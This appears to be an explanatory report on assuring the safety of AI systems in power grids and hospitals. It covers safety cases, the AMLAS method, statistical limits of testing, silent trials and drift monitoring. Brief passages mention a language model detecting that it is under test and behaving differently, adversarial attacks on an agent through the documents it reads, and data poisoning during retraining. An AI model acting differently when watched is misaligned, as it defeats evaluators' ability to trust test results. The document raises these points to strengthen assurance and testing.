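The battery never overloads the line because the switch operates by the time the flow reaches 94 megawatts, the flow can then rise by at most 6 megawatts more, and the AI system can't interfere. A reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the row of the table that seems wrong.

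The links between evidence and claims need as much care as the evidence itself. Tests of the battery on a mild day support G2 only if there is a reason to think heat doesn't slow the controller. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

### Six stages for a learned component

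The battery's case includes no claim about the quality of the AI system's decisions, because the switch limits their effect. If a model screens X-rays for cancer, the case has to include claims about the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building this part of a case. Each of the method's six stages ends with a section of argument in GSN.

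| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the component, given the rest of the system | The component meets these requirements in the environment described |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones | The measurable requirements express the original ones, and the model satisfies them |
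| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, three separate data sets, and a log of how the team made them | The data is good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Results of tests, proofs or both, and a log of how the team kept verification independent | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs its developers never had |
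| 6. Deployment | A log of the errors to expect, and tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios | The component still meets its requirements once it is installed and working |

For the cancer model, the team would first ask how thoroughly a clinician checks each result, since this affects how much the model has to catch alone. In the second stage, the team would turn "finds cancers reliably" into rates of correct and false detections, and might add that rotating the image by up to 15 degrees must not change the answer.

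In the third stage, the team checks that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from machines that British hospitals don't use would not be relevant. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure as an example of poor balance, because 93.6 per cent of its training data came from male patients. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. To recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, a model would need examples of 16,856 combinations. The team is unlikely to fill every gap, so it has to record the remaining gaps and why they are acceptable.

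The people who collect the verification data look for cases where the model fails, and they keep this data from its developers. Otherwise the developers could fix those particular failures without fixing the general weakness. In the last stage, a hospital might run the system for six months with clinicians free to overrule it. The team may return to an earlier stage because of what it finds at any point.

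*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the part of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It reports 34 items of safety evidence in a full application of AMLAS, which is a lot of work for a single component. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It also depends on the safety requirements being correct at the start, so it can't make up for a hazard analysis that missed something.

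The argument for those requirements belongs in the assurance case for the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's companion method for building that case. According to York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the method covers the complete system and its surroundings, and has its own safety process and argument patterns.

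York's later work extends to general-purpose models. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose one overall argument for AI systems of any capability, with effort in proportion to the risk. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the argument combines AMLAS and SACE with a third York method, on ethics.

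Feakins and colleagues, also at York, think developers of the most advanced models use the name "safety case" without following enough of the practice. They say the published outlines mostly concern the moment of release, and base the claim that a model is safe on its developer having tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because its test flights ended without a crash. In their own example, the argument for each hazard covers development, release and the period afterwards.

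### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little or too much of either can be fatal, and experts disagree about the right doses. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of both. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, receiving a reward if a patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient had died.

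Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to this system. They worked with expert clinicians to choose four hazards, which were giving too little or too much of each treatment. They then counted how often patients in the records were in the relevant condition, and how often their clinicians had taken the unsafe action.

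| Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Times patients were in this condition | Clinicians took the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

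The AI Clinician chose the unsafe action less often than the clinicians for three of the hazards. For the third in the table, which had only 661 cases, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, deducting 30 points for each unsafe action. Across the 984,269 decisions in the data, the clinicians took an unsafe action 21,489 times. The original system would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12 per cent less often than the clinicians.

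The retrained system was therefore still recommending thousands of doses that its own designers had defined as dangerous. As with the learned heating controller, penalties in training didn't prevent every violation, whereas a simple filter on the output could have. The counts also come from the training data, while under AMLAS, verification should use data that the developers haven't seen.

It is also unclear how many of the clinicians' decisions were mistakes. Some patients with bleeding in the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some untreated patients were probably dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients near the end of life but accept that some remained. They did not assess whether patients would have done better on the recommended doses, which is hard to establish from records of clinicians' decisions.

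The project left out AMLAS's data management stage and field testing, so it produced only part of a safety case. In GSN, the goals for those parts would have diamonds under them to show that they are undeveloped. The project's paper describes the first AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used on patients as it stood.

Later research has looked at how doctors respond to the system. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios, chosen to include cases where the system's doses differed from those in the records. But the main gap is still the reliance on past records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence on AI for managing fluids in sepsis still comes from such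 records, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

### Looking for what would defeat the argument

The possibility that clinicians had good reasons for their "unsafe" decisions is an example of a defeater, a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a record of the battery's line carrying 101 megawatts last July. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true.

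The battery's proof has an undercutting defeater if the flow meter reads 1 megawatt too low. When the meter shows 92, the true flow is 93 and the switch doesn't operate. One second later the flow can be 95, and it can reach 101 before the trusted controller stops it. The team can resolve this defeater by lowering the switching threshold to 91 megawatts, then record the defeater and the change in the assurance case.

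*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 examines a case from three perspectives:

- From the positive perspective, the team builds a sound argument. It uses only five kinds of step, and these should be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Any doubt then concerns the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can find it.
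- From the negative perspective, the team searches for defeaters and tries to resolve each one. It may even write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.
- From the residual perspective, the team lists the doubts it couldn't resolve. Somebody has to accept these before the system goes into use.

The last step depends on judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a published case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in that case is that monitoring detects all new kinds of attack within a day. The case lists a defeater against the evidence for this claim, but leaves open whether the problem will be fixed or accepted. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so its users have to set their own thresholds.

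### Why confidence figures mislead

A manager with 40 claims to review may want a single number. One proposal is to count defeaters, so a team that has resolved nine of the ten it found would report 9|10. This doesn't show whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal. A team that barely looked for defeaters could also find two, resolve both and report 2|2, which looks perfect.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate claims gives the probability that all of them are true only if the claims are independent. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and experts are 95 per cent confident in each. Multiplying gives 60 per cent. If the claims all depend on one doubtful assumption, they may be true or false together, and the probability could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two claims can be false at once, it is 50 per cent.

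The more dangerous mistake is to multiply doubts as if they were independent. Suppose a proof and a simulation each support the claim that the battery's switch operates in time, and experts think each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. Multiplying these figures leaves only 1 per cent of doubt. But the proof and the simulation use the same assumption about how fast the flow can rise. If most of the doubt concerns that assumption, nearly all of the 10 per cent remains.

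Nobody can assign a figure to a hazard they haven't thought of, so such hazards don't affect the result. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Assurance 2.0 does let experts assign subjective probabilities to how strongly evidence supports a claim. These probabilities can help a team decide where to look next, but they shouldn't determine whether a system goes into service.

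### Bringing in an outsider

People who have spent two years building a system are poorly placed to find the defeaters in their own case. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for assessors from outside the organisation. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for six groups, from senior managers to the people the system affects
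- a matrix that grades both the work and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for a report with an overall grade, modelled on financial auditing

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They also showed the procedure to six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit organisation.

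The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had built the document tool because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. Nobody had consulted the intended users properly, and the tool never went into service. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know how the agency's tool affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so knowledge had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation has the resources for only one assessment, it should do the assessment early.

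The experts mostly thought the procedure was complete and easy to learn. However, some interviewees struggled with the technical questions, and one expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The study is small and exploratory. The researchers ran both trials themselves and did not collect the systems' data, test results or documentation, so they tested only the half of the procedure that examines how people worked. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that helped fund the research.

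Neither system was in critical infrastructure, and the grades don't amount to a safety case. The matrix also weights every topic equally, so a good overall grade could hide one serious weakness, as with Idaho National Laboratory's scores. An outside assessor of the battery would have to ask what could make G1 false.

### The Nimrod case and its lessons

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm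 this.

Critics cite the Nimrod as an example of how people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence in favour and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about how much safety cases would improve the safety of advanced AI. Sceptics fear that they would be expensive, give false assurance and do little to change the behaviour of less responsible companies. A thick document with neat diagrams may also discourage a busy board from asking questions.

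There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Industries that adopted them usually changed other things at the same time, and serious accidents are too rare to compare rates easily. If a plant has one every 100 years on average, it would take roughly 5,000 plant-years with safety cases and another 5,000 without to show reliably that they halve the rate. Methods for assessing AI have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

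Supporters of assurance cases accept most of Haddon-Cave's findings. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" when a case merely approves a decision already taken. To avoid this, they recommend building the case from the start of development, as a record of how the team found and reduced risks. To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby propose deliberately searching for defeaters. Haddon-Cave also wanted better cases, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to change the attitude of the people who write them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered that name and rejected it.

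Supporters can also point out that a board has to decide about the battery whether or not anyone writes a safety case. Without one, the board's reasons may never be recorded, and an investigator would have less to examine after an accident. This is a good argument for writing the reasoning down, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would have found the leak if someone had told them to look for defeaters. They might have listed a few minor ones and resolved them all.

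Researchers would not have to wait for accidents to test the narrower claim that structured cases help reviewers find flaws. They could plant flaws in the evidence for a system, such as a proof that refers to the wrong sensor. They would then give half of the reviewers the evidence as a structured case and the other half the same evidence as separate reports, and count the flaws each group found.

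## How much can testing show?

Most of the evidence in an assurance case for a learned component comes from tests, and engineers disagree about how much tests can show. Some regard trials, simulation and field experience as the only evidence of how such a component behaves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. Others reply that no affordable amount of testing can demonstrate failure rates as low as infrastructure requires.

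### The rule of three

Suppose a protection system for a power line has responded correctly to all of n test demands. Its true probability of failure, p, may still be above zero. To find the highest plausible p, assume that the demands are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, engineers reject any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest p they accept satisfies:

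(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

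The rule also shows how much testing a target requires. A target of 0.0001 failures per demand, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, requires about 30,000 demands without a failure. If real demands come once a year, that would take 30,000 years, but a simulator that takes ten seconds per demand would finish in three and a half days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 demands. If the team then repairs the fault, the system has changed and, strictly, the team has to start testing again.

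Testing a system against a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes about 30 million hours of operation, or 3,400 years. Ten thousand identical units could accumulate those hours in about four months. A maker of insulin pumps or radio equipment may have that many units in service, but its customers bear the risk while the evidence is collected.

### Two classic arguments against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target of the kind used for aircraft, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

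The two NASA researchers also looked at ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as its developers remove faults. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

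One way to make a program more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate 3 joint failures per 100 million hours, a rate over 300 times lower than the real one. When researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

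Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. To an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program, 1,000 hours without failure imply only an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failure. They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

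These arguments are decisive against the strictest targets, but much weaker against a target of 0.0001 failures per demand. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the one-in-a-billion target needs 1.3 years of testing. Someone must also be able to check the answers at that speed, which is hard when the right answer is a matter of judgement.

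Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the plant so that no software needs extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidance that never allowed engineers to assume a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) thinks engineers should calculate a failure rate wherever they can, because otherwise they may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that this won't always be practical.

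### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. In a Bayesian calculation, they state how confident they already are, then adjust that confidence as results come in. But stating their initial confidence in full requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and if the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities they chose.

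Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of an assessor's beliefs, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this system fails at most once in a million demands". The method then assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. It assigns 90 per cent probability to a failure rate of exactly one in a million, and 10 per cent to a rate just above the target of 0.0001, where a test is least likely to reveal that the system misses the target.

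The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the system is good and needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each demand without a failure multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.000001)/(1 − 0.0001), or about 1.0001, so reaching 19 to 1 takes about 7,500 failure-free demands. The table applies the same calculation to other starting points.

| Confidence before testing that the system fails at most once in a million demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in 0.0001 |
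|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 75% | 18,600 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the required testing by three-quarters, while weak evidence raises it above what the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars cause no more fatal accidents than human drivers. A Bayesian calculation requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident.

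The saving depends on whether the 90 per cent figure is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that long service later showed to be good. But even a perfect record gives limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12. Confirming by testing alone that each of those ten systems failed less than once in a million demands would have taken three million demands per system. A utility may be able to justify strong confidence in a simple trusted controller and its switch, but it will find this much harder for the neural network they supervise.

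Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately conservative figures can lead to bad decisions later, and that it is better to be candid about everything one knows. For instance, a hospital that exaggerates the risk of an alert may keep a manual routine that misses more patients. This is a good argument when comparing two imperfect options. But when a regulator has to decide whether a system meets a fixed limit, a pessimistic calculation from one stated belief is better, because others can challenge it more easily than a complete set of beliefs that only its author can explain.

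### When tests are not independent

Every calculation so far assumes that each result is independent evidence, but infrastructure records contain fewer independent results than their size suggests. A year of hourly demand forecasts contains 8,760 results but covers only one winter. If a severe ice storm comes once in 20 years on average, a year-long trial has a 95 per cent chance of missing one.

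Patients in one hospital share its staff, scanners and laboratory, so their results may be correlated. A hypothetical trial might have 1,000 patients from each of 30 hospitals, with a correlation of just 0.01 between results from the same hospital. The usual statistical correction divides the number of patients by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the 30,000 patients provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. If the trial records no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

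Attackers choose their inputs, so the assumption that test inputs resemble those in use fails when a system is attacked. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and the results then show only how it behaves under test.

Passing more tests can reduce confidence in a system if the results might not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but suspects that the test results may be correlated. As tests pass without a failure, the assessor's justified confidence in the 0.0001 target rises at first and then falls. A very long run without failures could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the program checking the answers missed some failures.

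Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, but it can still have a limit. If an assessor starts with 70 per cent confidence that the system is fault-free and a 10 per cent suspicion that successive results are positively correlated, Salako and Zhao's formula gives a limit of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent, however many tests follow. Harder tests from another team, or a separate check on the answers, would help the assessor more than running more of the same tests. Nobody can assume a large neural network is fault-free, so an engineer who tests one has more reason to worry about the quality of the tests than their number.

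Operational records have a similar weakness. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs that record each failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The type matters for a monitor that can stop a vehicle, because a false alarm causes a needless stop and a miss may cause a collision. The same problem would arise with a grid monitor whose log counts "errors" without separating needless disconnections from missed overloads.

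### From the test to the grid and the ward

Rare-event simulation addresses the shortage of dangerous situations by making them more common, then correcting the results. Suppose a grid is in danger only when two particular lines fail in the same hour, and each fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, an ordinary simulation would need about a million simulated hours to produce one double failure. With a method called importance sampling, engineers can instead set each probability to 0.1, which gives them about 100 double failures in every 10,000 runs on which to test an AI controller. They then multiply each case by (0.001/0.1)², or 0.0001, to recover its true frequency.

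The correction uses the probabilities that the engineers put in. If one storm tends to bring down both lines, the double failure might happen ten times as often as they assumed, and the results would not reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used importance sampling to test complete self-driving systems, and that such approaches typically need a validated simulation model or very detailed data. A grid operator can partly validate its model by comparing simulated and recorded frequencies of events that are uncommon but not extreme, such as single line trips and voltage dips, but it must still extrapolate from these to the events that matter most.

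Hospitals can test a model on current patients without exposing them to its advice. In a silent trial, the model runs on live records, but staff can't see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that, unlike a test on old records, a silent trial shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the model impractical.

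Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long a child with heart disease will stay in hospital (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays. From September 2024 to May 2025, another team tested ChatGPT and Gemini on decisions to discharge patients from intensive care, also without showing staff the answers (*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*).

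Trials of this size can measure ordinary accuracy well, but not rare harm. Even 1,052 admissions without a serious error would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 350 on the rate of such errors. A silent trial doesn't show what clinicians would do with the output, or whether patients would benefit. It can also make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, if the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a nurse independently notices and prevents it.

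Testing practice is also uneven. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting, and that hospitals have no formal guidance for them. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10 per cent of FDA-authorised AI devices.

Multi-site validation tests whether a result holds elsewhere. The four-site evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model showed that even the right alert threshold may differ between sites. The sites tested are also a small sample. If a model met its target at four hospitals chosen at random, it could still miss the target at up to 53 per cent of hospitals, based on the exact version of the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 successful sites, the upper limit would be about 10 per cent.

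Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a clean safety record in one place counts as evidence in another. If the cars have driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that a second city is no more dangerous for them needs about 19 million more miles there, while one who is only 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. A hospital or utility that relies on another's results therefore needs good evidence that the two sites are alike, not just a vendor's assurance.

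### What would settle it for each role

Forecasting models are the easiest systems to assess, because each forecast can soon be compared with the actual value. A utility can run a new model alongside its existing one for a full year, having agreed beforehand to score the days of highest demand and worst weather separately. It should also test the new model on past extremes that the developers haven't used in training. If the new model is better on ordinary days and no worse on extreme ones, the utility still has to decide how much reserve to hold for weather outside both models' training and test data.

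The deciding evidence for an AI adviser is a trial that compares outcomes with and without its advice, after a silent trial has shown that the model works on local data. *AI as an intervention* recommends this order because randomised trials are expensive. A hospital group would need about 6,000 patients in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20 to 18 per cent, and more if it randomised whole wards. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* points out that in emergency triage, randomisation and consent may be infeasible, and the trial itself could delay care. In that case, a hospital could introduce the tool one site at a time and compare results before and after, though this gives weaker evidence.

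A controller's owner should first decide which part has to meet the strict target. If that part is a trusted controller with a switch, 30,000 varied demands on a validated simulator, tests on the installed equipment and, where possible, a proof could be enough to settle a claim of 0.0001 failures per demand. The learned controller would then need only enough testing to show that it is useful and seldom triggers the switch. If the learned controller itself must meet a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, testing before use can't show that it does. Only a large fleet could supply enough operating hours, and its use should start where failures do little harm.

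It is often unclear what counts as one trial of an agent. Repairing 300 network faults without a failure would put the agent's failure rate below about 1 per cent, but only for the same mix of faults, with the same tools and permissions. An operator could settle a narrow claim by specifying the faults, tools and permissions in advance, then having the agent plan repairs for live faults without carrying them out. Engineers would judge these plans alongside human ones without knowing which were which. A separate team would also have to attack the agent through the tickets and documents it reads and report how much effort each successful attack took, because ordinary repairs don't show how hard the agent is to attack.

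## Does assurance survive updates and changing conditions?

Test results describe one version of a system in the conditions of the test. A hospital that approves stroke-detection software in January may have a newer version, a different scanner, or both by June. The hospital then has to decide how much of the original evidence still applies.

Regulators and engineers disagree about how to approve changes to a model. Some would freeze the model and approve each change separately. Others would approve in advance a process for changing the model, and let its maker use that process without asking again.

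One argument for freezing a model is that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights, and strictly speaking, testing has to start again after any repair. Each round of retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. If a model keeps learning in use, it may change without anyone checking the result. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that such an algorithm could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

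Supporters of approved processes reply that a hospital keeps changing even if the model is frozen. They also doubt that regulators could review every update. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of bottlenecks that would delay improvements for patients. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. If every maker retrained its device once a quarter, the FDA would have to review about 5,000 changes a year. It authorised 168 AI devices in all of 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

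### How an unchanged model gets worse

The simplest cause is input drift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner whose images are grainier than those in the training data, or a city may have a hotter summer than any in the grid operator's records. Engineers can detect input drift quickly because they can compare recent inputs with the training data without knowing the correct outputs. But many such changes do no harm, so an alarm about inputs is only a reason to investigate further.

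The relation between a model's inputs and the correct output can also change, which engineers call concept drift. Suppose a town used to draw 500 megawatts from the grid at noon on a sunny spring day. After thousands of households fit solar panels, it draws 420 megawatts in the same weather. A forecasting model that uses the weather and the date receives the same inputs as before, so monitoring those inputs doesn't reveal the change. The operator can find the error only by comparing forecasts with actual demand, which takes hours. Checking a medical model's diagnosis against the patient's actual condition can take weeks.

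Feedback is harder to detect, because people act on a prediction and their actions alter the data. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are heading for a crisis. The software flags 80 of them, and prompt treatment prevents the crisis in 40 of those. The records now show 60 crises, of which the software flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67 per cent instead of 80 because the treatment it prompted was successful. If its maker retrains it on these records, it may also learn that patients like those whose crises were prevented are in little danger.

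Grid operators have the same problem when a forecast of very high demand leads them to ask large customers to cut consumption, which keeps demand below the forecast. A model retrained on the metered figures will underestimate demand on the next such day unless the operator adds back the demand it prevented. In either case, the owner needs a record of what people did after each prediction and what happened next.

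### Why it takes months to confirm a decline

Suppose the stroke software detected 85 per cent of strokes when the hospital approved it, and its true sensitivity has since fallen to 75 per cent. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed, and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed strokes it needs is:

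n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

p₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.85, and p₁ is the new one, 0.75. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The numerator is 0.587 + 0.365, about 0.952. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 91 strokes. A hospital group that confirms seven strokes a week needs 13 weeks to reach that number.

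| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed strokes needed | Time at seven a week |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 25 | About 4 weeks |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 13 weeks |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 49 weeks |

In those 13 weeks the software misses about nine strokes that it would have detected before, and the test still has a one in five chance of showing nothing. The real delay is longer, because someone has to find the missed strokes, usually from later scans or discharge records.

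Combining data from several groups helps only if the decline affects them all. Four such groups together would confirm 28 strokes a week and could detect the same fall in just over three weeks. But if sensitivity falls at only one of the four, combined sensitivity drops only from 85 to 82.5 per cent, and detecting that would take about 1,317 strokes, or 47 weeks. A manufacturer that looks only at the combined figure would therefore notice the problem long after the affected group could have found it from its own data.

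More frequent testing brings more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 models once a quarter, using a threshold that gives each test a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it runs 80 tests a year and can expect about four false alarms even if no model has changed. If it checks the accumulated data every week at the same threshold, false alarms become more common still, so it needs a stricter threshold at each check.

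### One full cycle

The delay is a good reason to watch for causes as well as results. In this example, the hospital group had one type of scanner when it approved the software. It has since bought a second type, which now scans half the patients. The software still detects 85 per cent of strokes on the old type but only 65 per cent on the new one, which gives the overall figure of 75 per cent.

Before any of this happens, the group records a baseline that includes the exact model version, the alert threshold, the scanner types, and the rates of missed strokes and false alerts for each scanner type. The baseline also includes assumptions about people, such as that a clinician reads every scan as usual.

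The group then sets up three monitors. One compares incoming images with those used in testing, another counts alerts per hundred scans, and the third compares alerts with confirmed strokes. Each has a trigger, a result that obliges a named person to act. If any scanner missing from the baseline triggers a review, the group learns of the problem on the first day. Even without that trigger, separate results for each type of scanner would cut the time needed to detect a fall to 65 per cent from 13 weeks to about seven, because detection takes 25 strokes and the new type scans 3.5 a week. During the review, radiologists read scans from the new type first.

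The team then does an impact analysis, sorting the claims in the assurance case by whether they still hold. The claim about sensitivity no longer holds. The claim that an alert reaches a specialist within five minutes is uncertain, because the new scanner produces larger files. The claim that outsiders can't read the images is unaffected if the network and accounts are the same.

The manufacturer retrains the model on images from both types of scanner, and the team verifies the affected claims again. This selective re-verification saves less work for a learned component than for ordinary software. A programmer who changes one function can often show that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining can change a neural network's answer to any input. Suppose the new version detects 84 per cent of strokes on the new scanner and 78 per cent on the old one. Overall sensitivity rises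 from 75 to 81 per cent, but falls for the half of patients examined on the old scanner. The team therefore has to repeat every test of the model, with a separate pass mark for each scanner. It can skip only the work on permissions, networks and other parts that the update didn't change.

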